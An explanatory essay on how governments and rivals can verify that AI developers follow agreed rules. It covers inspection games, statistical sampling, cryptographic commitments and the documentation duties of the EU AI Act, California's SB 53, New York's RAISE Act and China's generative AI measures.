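# Verifying compliance with AI rules when the other party may be hiding something

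## The problem of checking a party that may be hiding something

Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping a rule, without relying on that party's word. Tax auditors, ticket inspectors and arms control agencies all do this. In AI governance, the term covers the ways a government, a company or a rival state could confirm that someone else is developing and using AI systems within agreed limits. Verification matters most when the party bound by a rule would gain by secretly breaking it.

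Suppose two AI developers agree not to deploy a model until it passes a given test, such as a test of how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Two states could make the same promise for the developers in their territory. Testing takes time, and a model that fails has to be repaired, so a side that secretly skips the test can deploy first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss such rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and explain that restraint by one side alone is unattractive because the careful state still faces the hazard from the other's untested system and has also weakened its own industry. Since both sides know this, each might sincerely want the rule and still refuse to sign it without some way to find out what the other is doing.

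The exact wording of the promise affects how hard it is to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI chips between rival states, includes a similar rule that also covers models a developer uses only internally. Examining the developer's public products would not reveal such a model.

### What verification is and is not

The verifier is the party that wants to confirm that another party, the inspected party, is complying. Technical papers call the inspected party the "prover", a term borrowed from computer security. In a mutual agreement, every party has both roles.

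Trust here means relying on the other side's promise without checking it. Transparency means the inspected party disclosing information about itself. Disclosure can help with verification, but a developer can publish a test report that is false, or one that is accurate about the models it covers but leaves out another model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that the EU, the US and China already have rules or initiatives for developers to report on their own systems, and concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Confidence-building measures, such as voluntary exchanges of information, are not verification either, because they are not designed to be checkable, though states can find them useful where no agreed regime exists.

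Greater transparency can also make the inspected party less secure. An inspector who counts weapons at a military base also learns about the base's weak points. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. The severity of the tradeoff depends on how much the verifier learns beyond the fact of compliance. A method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else would avoid the tradeoff, so much technical work goes into developing such methods.

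Enforcement is what the parties do once they have found a violation. Nuclear non-proliferation separates it from verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A verifier's findings deter nobody if no consequence follows. Verification is also useful when nobody is cheating. Harack and colleagues note that it lets a compliant party demonstrate its compliance openly and continuously. An honest developer with a suspicious rival therefore has its own reasons to want inspectors.

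Some promises cannot be verified. A pledge to develop AI with good intentions is one, because nothing observable distinguishes keeping it from breaking it. A rule against deploying a model before it passes a given test does leave traces, at least in principle: a model, a score, a date, and the computers that ran the model. But the test itself may be poor, and a verifier can establish beyond doubt that a model scored below some limit even if that limit doesn't track the danger. Baker and colleagues set this problem aside as a matter of writing good rules rather than verifying compliance, and the same division applies here. A party might also refuse to cooperate with a check, and the usual remedy is to make refusal itself a violation.

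### Declared and undeclared activity

Verifying the test rule has two parts. The verifier needs to know whether the developer's reports about its models, test results and computer use are true, and whether what they describe is allowed. It also needs to know whether the developer left anything out. Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on this division between declared (reported) and undeclared (unreported) activity, which they adapted from a scheme the IAEA uses.

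Violations can involve declared or undeclared activity, and each kind takes two forms. A declaration can be false, as when a developer claims that the model now serving customers is the one that passed testing but has since retrained or replaced it. A declaration can also be accurate and still describe a violation, as when a developer openly reports a deployment and hopes nobody notices that the required test result is missing. In undeclared activity, the developer might run an untested model on computers the verifier knows about, during hours it reports as other work, or on computers the verifier doesn't know about. These computers are large collections of AI chips, whose processing work the field calls compute. Baker and colleagues organize the problem around compute because large-scale AI requires it and because chips are bulkier and easier to count than data or algorithms. They propose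 six largely independent ways of covering all four possibilities, some built into or attached to the chips and some relying on people.

If declared activity is compliant and there is no undeclared activity, then all activity is compliant. A cheat can violate either condition, and a rational one picks the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. For example, if a regime caught 95% of false declarations and 10% of hidden data centers, its detection rate would be near 10% against a developer that could afford to build a hidden data center. Catching 99% of false declarations would barely change that. However, a hidden data center is expensive and a false log entry is not, so some cheats will accept a higher risk of detection to save money. A patient cheat could also spread small violations over several routes, each too small to attract attention.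 Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this by setting the reporting threshold for each route lower than the agreement as a whole requires.

### Why an absence is hard to prove

Checking for undeclared activity is harder than checking what has been declared. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no equivalent way to prove that it lacks one. Similarly, a developer can give a credible account of what a given research team did last year, but it can hardly show that it has no other teams or buildings. A verifier that has searched and found nothing still cannot rule out activity in the places it has not searched.

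Harack and colleagues describe three practices that help verifiers cope with this imbalance but don't remove it. First, inspection regimes start from declarations, because a declaration is a finite list of concrete claims that the verifier can test one by one. Second, verifiers look for omissions and inconsistencies, such as a data center whose power supply far exceeds what its declared chips would need. Third, they can track any input that is both necessary and limited in quantity. Suppose a country is known to hold 100,000 advanced AI chips and the verifier has accounted for the full working time of 97,000. The verifier has not ruled out an untested model, but it has shown that any such model runs on at most 3,000 chips, which may be too few to matter.

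That argument replaces an unbounded search with subtraction, and it is the strongest answer available to the problem of absence, but it works only if the total is right. If the country has a secret chip factory or has smuggled chips in, the 100,000 is wrong and the remainder means little. Harack and colleagues concede this and reply that money and skilled people are also finite, so a country that invests heavily in known production has less left for secret production. Those limits allow a rough estimate of what might be hidden.

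### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Since certainty is out of reach, the verifier needs a way to say how far a given finding should shift its opinion. Probability theory supplies one. What matters is how much more often the finding turns up when the party is honest than when it is cheating. The ratio of the two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, and it enters the calculation like this:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if cheating ÷ chance of the evidence if honest)

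A verifier may learn almost nothing from a clean report. In an example with invented numbers, the verifier starts with a 20% suspicion that the developer has deployed an untested model, and the developer then reports that every model passed. Honest developers file a clean report 98% of the time and make clerical mistakes the other 2%. Cheats file one 95% of the time, because they write whatever the form requires. Out of 1,000 such developers, 200 cheat and 190 of those file clean reports, while 784 of the 800 honest ones do. Cheats therefore file 190 of the 974 clean reports, or 19.5%, so a clean report lowers the verifier's suspicion by only half a percentage point.

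If the report is replaced with a check that cheats pass only 10% of the time, and honest developers still pass 98% of the time, then 20 cheats and 784 honest developers pass. The chance that a developer who passes is cheating is now about 2.5%. All of the improvement comes from making it harder to pass while cheating, so the figure to ask about for any proposed form, audit or sensor is how often cheats would pass it. Length and detail in a document help only to the extent that they make a false version harder to produce. A second check helps when a cheat has to defeat it separately, but a second clean report from the same office adds very little, because whoever was willing to falsify one will falsify both.

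The same calculation shows how much a failed check should raise suspicion. Under the stronger check, 90% of cheats fail and so do 2% of honest developers. With a starting suspicion of 20%, a failure raises the suspicion to about 92%. If only one developer in a hundred cheats, however, a failure raises it to about 31%, and more than two thirds of the alarms are false. These figures are also illustrative, but cheating may well be rare in practice. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of inspection, observes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases and that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms. When cheating is rare, a verifier that treats every anomaly as proof of bad faith will mostly accuse innocent developers, but dismissing anomalies would let cheats pass off violations as errors. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*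 recommends that the parties first test the equipment to learn its ordinary errors, and agree in advance on a sequence of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends in a finding of either fault or malice.

### Checking a sample

No verifier can examine everything a large developer does. A data center produces an enormous number of records of the jobs its chips have run, and people have neither the time nor usually the permission to read them all. Random sampling gets around much of this. If a fraction *f* of the records shows a violation and the verifier draws *n* of them at random, each draw misses with probability 1 − *f*, all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and so

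chance of finding at least one bad record = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one record in a thousand comes from an untested model, a random sample of 3,000 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one such record. That chance is nearly the same whether the developer holds ten million records or ten billion. The sample size needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by *f*, the fraction of records that come from an untested model.

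The formula also shows that sampling works poorly when bad records are very rare. If one record in ten thousand is bad, 3,000 draws have only about a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance. If the violation is a single brief job among ten million, 3,000 draws have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore better suited to violations that leave many records, such as serving an untested model to the public for months, than to rules that one short act can break. The chance of detection also falls if the examiner misses bad records. If the examiner recognizes only half of the bad records it draws, the 95% in the first example drops to about 78%. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise, and they give this as one reason to limit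 verification to large-scale AI.

A more serious weakness of sampling, known since the field began, is that the inspected party may tamper with the collection from which the inspector draws. Dresher (1962) warned of this in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests. If the inspected party has removed incriminating items from the collection, even a perfectly random sample will miss them. Modern proposals deal with part of this problem through cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix a record in advance without revealing it. The developer hands over the codes as the work happens, the verifier later picks some at random, and the developer must produce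 records that match. This stops the developer from rewriting a record after learning that the verifier has chosen it, but it does not reveal records that were left out of the collection. Sampling, however well done, is therefore mainly a tool for checking declared activity.

### The inspection game

So far we have treated cheating as a fixed quantity, such as a 20% chance or a fraction of records. In practice, the cheat and the inspector each try to anticipate what the other will do. Researchers began applying game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, to this problem in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection Games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), describes how the results have since been used in many fields that involve inspection.

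In the simplest version of the problem, a verifier chooses whether to inspect, and the other party chooses whether to comply or cheat. In an invented example, the other party gets 0 for complying, gains 10 if it cheats undetected, and loses 30 if it is caught.

| | Party complies | Party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | 0 | −30 |
| Verifier stays away | 0 | +10 |

If the verifier inspects at random with probability *p*, and inspections never miss, cheating yields on average 10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p*, or 10 − 40*p*. Cheating therefore loses on average once *p* exceeds 25%. If inspections catch only half of the violations they encounter, the average becomes 10 − 20*p*, and *p* must exceed 50%. If they catch fewer than a quarter, cheating still yields a gain on average even when the verifier inspects every time.

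*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the general condition: a party complies when the overall chance of detection exceeds *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*), where *d* is the gain from undetected cheating and *b* is the loss on detection. The threshold therefore depends on the penalty as much as on the gain. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) had already made a political version of this argument. The risk of detection may not deter a government that does not expect the consequences to outweigh its gains, and the consequences depend on how world opinion and the injured country react. Better sensors can make up for weak enforcement only to a point. If the injured country is likely only to protest, the 30 in the illustration might fall to 5, which would raise the required detection rate from 25% to 67%.

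False alarms also raise the detection rate needed to deter violations, since a party that suffers for violations it did not commit has less to lose by committing them. Suppose, again for illustration, that inspection is constant, that one in ten inspections of a compliant party leads to a false accusation, and that the party loses 20 each time. Compliance then brings an average loss of 2, and the required detection rate rises from 25% to 30%.

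### A cheat who has to stay hidden

The reasoning above assumes an adversary who is willing to cheat but unwilling to get caught, which cryptographers call a "covert adversary". In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell placed this type between two older models, one who follows the protocol but snoops on the data and one who will do anything at all. They thought it fairly described much of business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure is embarrassing and damaging. Each protocol against covert adversaries has a deterrence factor, the minimum chance that an attempt to cheat will be detected. In their basic construction, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. A party that has rigged one copy runs a 50% risk of exposure. With ten copies, all but one of which are opened, the factor rises to 90%.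 Cheating can still succeed, because the protocol guarantees only a minimum risk of exposure.

In AI agreements, this shifts much of the burden onto the cheat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says cheating is deterred when the likelihood of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. It contrasts the verifier with the defender of a fortress, whose attacker can try as often as it likes and needs to succeed only once. A covert cheat fails for good the first time it is exposed. If each violation carries an independent 25% risk of detection, the illustrative figure used earlier, a party that cheats ten times has less than a 6% chance of going undetected.

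That sentence depends heavily on the word "independent". The same draft acknowledges that a state can secretly rehearse its evasion on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use it only once it works reliably, in which case the tenth attempt may be hardly riskier than the first. The other weak spot is the assumption that exposure hurts. Aumann and Lindell note that parties weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit, rather than avoiding exposure no matter what. The covert model seems a reasonable fit for a developer seeking a few weeks' head start. But if a state believes one undetected sprint would give it a decisive and lasting advantage, the gain could exceed any penalty the other side can impose, and the risk of exposure would no longer deter it.

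### Why some cheating persists, and what an announcement changes

Violations continue in the game as described, even though a 25% inspection rate is enough to deter them. If the inspected party always complied, each inspection would waste money, and the verifier would be tempted to skip it. Once the verifier skips inspections, the inspected party gains by cheating again. Neither "always comply" nor "always cheat" is stable, and the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is one where both sides act at random.

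Avenhaus works this out for ticket control on Munich's public transport. Passengers dodge the fare at a rate equal to the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, and inspectors check at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine. With an illustrative fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 and a checking cost of 1.50, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% travel without paying. Munich's actual inspection rate was close to the predicted one, but the city treasurer complained that inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspected that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors, so that the checks were no longer truly random.

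The AI case works the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the earlier payoffs and perfect inspections still apply, that each inspection lowers the verifier's payoff by 1, and that a missed violation lowers it by 20 while a caught one lowers it no further. In equilibrium, the verifier inspects 25% of the time and the developer cheats 5% of the time. The developer's payoffs determine the inspection rate and the verifier's determine the cheating rate, so a harsher penalty lets the verifier inspect less often but doesn't reduce cheating. To do that, the verifier has to make inspections less burdensome or find a way to bind itself to an inspection policy.

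Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, saw that the inspector can announce in advance how often it will inspect, while the other party, having promised to comply, cannot very well announce how often it will cheat. Suppose the verifier publicly commits to a rate just above 25% and keeps the dates secret. The developer can no longer hope that inspections will lapse, so its best course is to comply every time. In the illustration, the verifier's average loss per round falls from 1 to about 0.25, and the developer is no worse off. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves the result for a general class of such games and imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel or some other randomizing device whose odds the other party can check. The commitment has to be credible, and it is little more than a statement of intent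 if the verifier's budget is up for renewal every year or its government may prefer not to embarrass a trading partner.

A fixed quota of inspections is weaker than a fixed rate. In the kind of game Dresher introduced, the inspector has a set number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them. Suppose the inspector has one visit for two periods, the party intends a single violation, and the illustrative gain and loss are again 10 and 30. According to von Stengel's formula, the inspector should use the visit in the first period with a probability of 20%, and otherwise keep it for the second. A party that waits has a one-in-five chance of finding the visit already used, in which case it can cheat without risk, so its average profit is 2. Announcing the schedule keeps the party honest only while a visit remains. A treaty that allows a small, countable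 number of inspections a year therefore lets a cheating party work out when it is safe to cheat. Deciding at random in every period whether to inspect, with no upper limit on visits, avoids this, but it makes costs unpredictable and means the host never knows how many visits to expect.

Officials have often objected that analysts of this school insult states by assuming they might cheat on agreements they have ratified. Avenhaus replies that the assumption is part of the method, because the only way to show that compliance is a party's best choice is to work out what it would get by cheating.

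### Trust, but verify

Ronald Reagan made a similar point more diplomatically with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", that he had learned from Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture. He used it again on December 8, 1987, at the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the Soviet Union, and Mikhail Gorbachev complained that he repeated it at every meeting. In 1988 testimony that Harack and colleagues quote, Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he went on to argue that the treaty's successive layers of procedures were good enough.

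Read literally, the proverb puts trust first. The parties act on each other's word, then use checks to confirm that they were right to do so. Under the test rule, a developer would deploy a model on its own assurance that the model had passed, and the verifier would sample the records later. Honest developers lose no time and cheats risk exposure, but by the time a cheat is exposed, the untested model has been running for months. If verification comes first, the model stays out of use until the verifier has the evidence. This can prevent harm as well as punish it, but it delays every honest developer and cannot stop the use of a model that nobody submits.

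States face the same choice before they sign an agreement. They held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until they had a workable way to verify compliance, but accepted a ban on biological weapons without one, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Where a secret violation would be dangerous and the parties start out as rivals, the evidence has to come first and be stronger. In the earlier illustration, a verifier who began with a 20% suspicion lowered it to 2.5% with a check that one cheat in ten could pass. A verifier who begins at 50% needs a check that only one cheat in forty can pass to reach the same 2.5%.

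## The case for relying on documentation and risk assessment

The cheapest way to check whether a developer follows a rule is to require it to document what it does. Most AI law now in force works this way. In the earlier example, a clean report lowered the verifier's suspicion by only half a percentage point, because cheating developers could file one almost as easily as honest ones. Supporters of documentation-based obligations (duties to write, keep, publish or file information about one's own systems) reply that the example omits most of what these duties do.

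### What a duty to write things down achieves

Developers already produce much of the documentation needed. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that a developer can meet some of California's disclosure duties with a system card or model card, the report that many companies already publish with a new model. Documentation requirements can also start early. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated verification built into chips to take a few years to develop and install widely, and says an incremental approach would have to begin with other techniques, such as self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. Documentation still takes effort. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers concede that late technical standards and slow national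 preparations had made the EU's rules a heavier burden than they expected.

Documents also cover judgments that no sensor can measure. A meter on a chip can show that the chip ran for nine hours, but not whether the test running on it measured weapons knowledge fairly, whether staff considered users who split a dangerous question into harmless pieces, or why managers judged the remaining risk tolerable. An outsider can examine these judgments only if someone has recorded the reasons for them.

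Writing documentation also forces a company to examine itself. An employee who has to report a test result must first find out whether anyone ran the test. A company that must set its pass mark before testing has to decide what counts as failure without knowing the result. This helps most with honest but disorganized companies, which verifiers may encounter more often than dishonest ones.

Having a named manager sign a test report makes that manager responsible for it. The company can't easily claim after an accident that nobody knew what the tests had found, and a manager who expects to answer for the report has a reason to ask questions before signing it.

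The last argument is that a reporting duty makes it easier to punish a developer for hiding a skipped test. Without one, the developer can say nothing, usually without breaking any law. Under a reporting duty, it has to admit that the test is missing, leave the answer blank, which is itself a violation, or invent a result. If it invents a result, a prosecutor has an offense to prove even if skipping the test did no harm.

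### What the EU requires for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the most paperwork for AI safety parts in products such as lifts and medical devices, and for uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or helping to run a power grid. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the rules as revised in July 2026.

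Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate those risks under intended use and foreseeable misuse, update the assessment with what it learns after release, and reduce the risks until it judges what remains acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand. The Act sets no figure for acceptable risk, so the provider both chooses and applies the standard.

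Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation before release. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's versions, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the computing resources used to build it, the origin of its training data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, but in general it must keep the logs only for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. An authority that opens an inquiry in the third year may therefore find that the logs of what the system did are gone, even though the documentation is still available.

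Article 43 determines who checks all this before release. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, credit and policing, the provider checks itself, without an outside party, under a procedure called internal control. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, checks its documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match that documentation.

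Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied official technical standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, the quality management system and documentation are examined by a notified body, an independent organization designated by a government to assess products. AI in lifts, medical devices and similar products follows the procedure set by the law for that product. The 2026 revision makes clear that adding a high-risk AI part does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

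Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and registers most of the listed systems in an EU database, much of which is public. Providers don't automatically send the technical documentation to any authority, but national authorities can demand it, along with any logs the provider controls, if they give reasons. A provider can also exempt a system in one of the listed areas from the high-risk rules by concluding that it poses no significant risk, provided that it documents and registers that conclusion. An authority can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules, but only after someone suspects the misclassification.

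None of these high-risk duties applies yet in December 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) says the revision entered into force on July 27, six days before the duties for listed uses were due to begin. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

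### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, document attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties come close to the test rule, but the Act sets no pass mark.

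The Act describes these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds the detail. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but other companies must show the Commission another adequate means. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to write a framework stating which risks they will accept, and to give the AI Office a report on each model when they bring it to market. The report must justify the release and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is more useful to a verifier than a general assurance of safety because the AI Office learns what would prove the company wrong, although the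 public receives at most a summary.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself through an interface or its source code. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

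### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that uses transparency to secure safety and accountability. The major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature made reports compulsory because it found that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. Its findings are reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law.

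A large developer must now publish and follow a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and decides whether to deploy a model. If a company writes in its framework that "we will not release a model that scores above this level", that rule becomes enforceable against it. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

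With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must involve a model assisting with weapons, committing certain crimes without meaningful oversight, or escaping control. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of risks from models the developer uses internally. These summaries cover models that an inspection of public products would miss. But the office doesn't receive the full assessments, and the developer decides which ones to carry out. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes,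 as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the developers, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

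In China, companies generally have to submit documentation before launch. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilizing people. The filing goes to the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, and includes a self-assessment report. An app that only calls a model another company has already filed needs only a lighter local registration. The regulator can require a company to explain its training data and algorithms. It publishes lists of the services it has accepted, but not the assessments. Chinese officials thus see more of the documentation than Californian officials do, and see it earlier. However, the assessments concentrate on unlawful content, and the measures don't cover models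 that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, including untested internal models.

### Descriptions, risk assessments and logs

These laws call for three kinds of document, and each gives a verifier a different kind of evidence.

| | Who writes it | What the writer asserts | What a reader can check from it alone | Omissions that leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System description | Engineers and compliance staff | What the system is and how the company built and tested it | Whether every required item is there, and whether versions, dates and figures agree | A second model, or a later change to the one on sale |
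| Risk assessment | Safety staff, with a manager's approval | Which dangers the company considered and why it accepts what remains | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence cited, and whether a well-known danger is missing | A failed test, or a danger that staff noticed and left out |
| Log | Software under the company's control | That a given event happened at a given time | Gaps, impossible times and events in the wrong order | Work on a machine that keeps no log, or events the software doesn't record |

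The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require descriptions, risk assessments and logs. California's SB 53 requires descriptions and summaries of risk assessments but no logs, so a reader there mostly sees conclusions.

A developer can mislead without writing anything false. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any single run of a test by luck. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the best result has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. Its description of the model is accurate, and its risk assessment cites a real score. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires all the test reports, so leaving out the failed runs would break the rule, but nobody reading the file could tell that they were missing. A log of the test server would show all five runs, if the server kept one and the developer didn't edit it.

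Logged events are hard to interpret without an explanation. A log might record that a model answered 4,000 questions on a Tuesday night, but only the other documents connect those answers to a weapons test, a pass mark and a decision to deploy. The three kinds of document are therefore more useful together than apart. A developer that falsifies one has to make the others agree with it, which becomes harder as the law requires more detail. This safeguard is limited when the same office controls all three.

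### What makes a document harder to fake

Penalties for false statements are the most direct remedy, but their size relative to other penalties matters. According to Osborne Clarke's account of the EU's high-risk rules, a provider can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its main duties, but only up to 1% for giving an authority misleading information in answer to a request. (For large companies, neither maximum can fall below a fixed sum in euros.) If a provider with a turnover of €10 billion has broken a main duty and an authority asks about it, an honest answer costs €300 million, assuming maximum fines. A lie costs nothing if it succeeds and €400 million if it fails, because the provider then pays both fines. Lying is therefore cheaper on average if the authority has less than a 75% chance of discovering the truth. This is the threshold from the inspection game, *d* ÷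 (*b* + *d*), with a gain *d* of €300 million and a loss *b* of €100 million.

For general-purpose models, the Commission can impose up to 3% for either offense. If it fined each separately, the threshold would fall to 50%. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, and the Act tells authorities to consider how far a company cooperated, which favors honesty. Even so, a penalty for lying deters best when it is large compared with the penalty for the offense the lie hides.

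A false summary is more likely to be discovered, and so riskier to write, when someone has the power to demand the raw records behind it, such as test outputs. The EU has such powers on paper for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted documents but gives no agency a routine right to read them, so the state's attorney general would have to obtain them through an investigation or a lawsuit.

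Employees can also expose a false document. Both the EU and California protect staff who report violations, and California's law specifically covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These are the people most likely to know about the four failed runs. A company that wants to falsify a risk assessment therefore has to worry that anyone who worked on it could report it.

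A record is stronger still if its author fixed it before knowing which parts anyone would examine. The cryptographic commitments described earlier do this for logs, and they would also help detect selective testing. If a developer had to send the regulator a short code identifying each test run before starting it, the four failed runs would leave four codes without a reported result. A provider could also file a code for its whole technical documentation when it registers a system, and use it later to prove that it had not rewritten the documentation after an accident. Either step would cost very little. The AI Act requires neither, and Article 12 specifies which events a system should be able to log but does not require that the logs be protected against later editing. The transparency report that SB 53 requires at launch has a similar but weaker effect, because it fixes the developer's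 account before outsiders have had much time to test the model.

### When honest and dishonest developers file the same paper

The main objection to relying on documentation and risk assessment is that a dishonest developer can file whatever the law requires, and its documents can look identical to an honest developer's. Its report may even be better, because it has thought harder about what the reader wants to see. On this view, longer forms mostly add work for honest companies.

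Defenders answer that liability changes what people dare to write. In the earlier example, 19.5% of clean reports came from cheats. Suppose the threat of punishment persuades half of the 200 cheats to comply. If the other 100 file clean reports at the same rate as before, they file 95, honest developers file 882, and the cheats' share falls to 9.7%. The form is no better at distinguishing cheats from honest developers, but fewer cheats are filling it in. If half of the remaining cheats also can't find a manager willing to sign, their share falls to about 5%, and the form distinguishes the two groups somewhat better. These numbers are invented, and a later section takes up the empirical question of how much liability affects real reports.

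The strength of this reply depends on the size of the penalty. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's main duties. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. Even with a 50% chance of exposure, the fine by itself would deter only violations worth less than $1 million, and a few weeks' lead over a competitor could be worth much more. A company caught lying may also lose customers, staff and lawsuits, and for a large developer those losses probably matter more than the fine.

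Liability can also make honest people write less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The duty to follow one's own framework also encourages vagueness, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a particular score, and cautious lawyers will prefer the safer wording. California's legislators addressed part of this concern by exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects an engineer who underestimated a danger, but it also offers a defense to one who deliberately avoided looking for it. Rules that demand specific contents, such as a numerical threshold and the result of every run, leave less room for either kind of evasion,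 but SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their approach.

Even large fines do little about a model that a developer never discloses. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for systemic risk both depend on how much computing went into training, and the developer is the first to know that figure. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, and must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. Until they can, a developer can evade the rules by hiding a whole training run instead of falsifying a report about it.

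Liability also requires a court with power over whoever writes the documents. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Rival states usually have no such court between them. A government that files a false declaration under a treaty can't be fined 3% of turnover as a company can, and it may be able to punish an official who tells the truth. Its documents can still give others specific claims to test, but a rival has little reason to believe those claims until someone has tested them.

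## The case for outside auditors and resident assessors

A developer's paperwork becomes stronger evidence once an outsider has compared it with the records, machines and people behind it. In an audit, someone outside the responsible team examines that team's work against a stated standard, with agreed access. Supporters see audits as a practical middle option because they require more of a developer than self-reporting does and, unlike monitoring built into chips, can begin with existing people and equipment.

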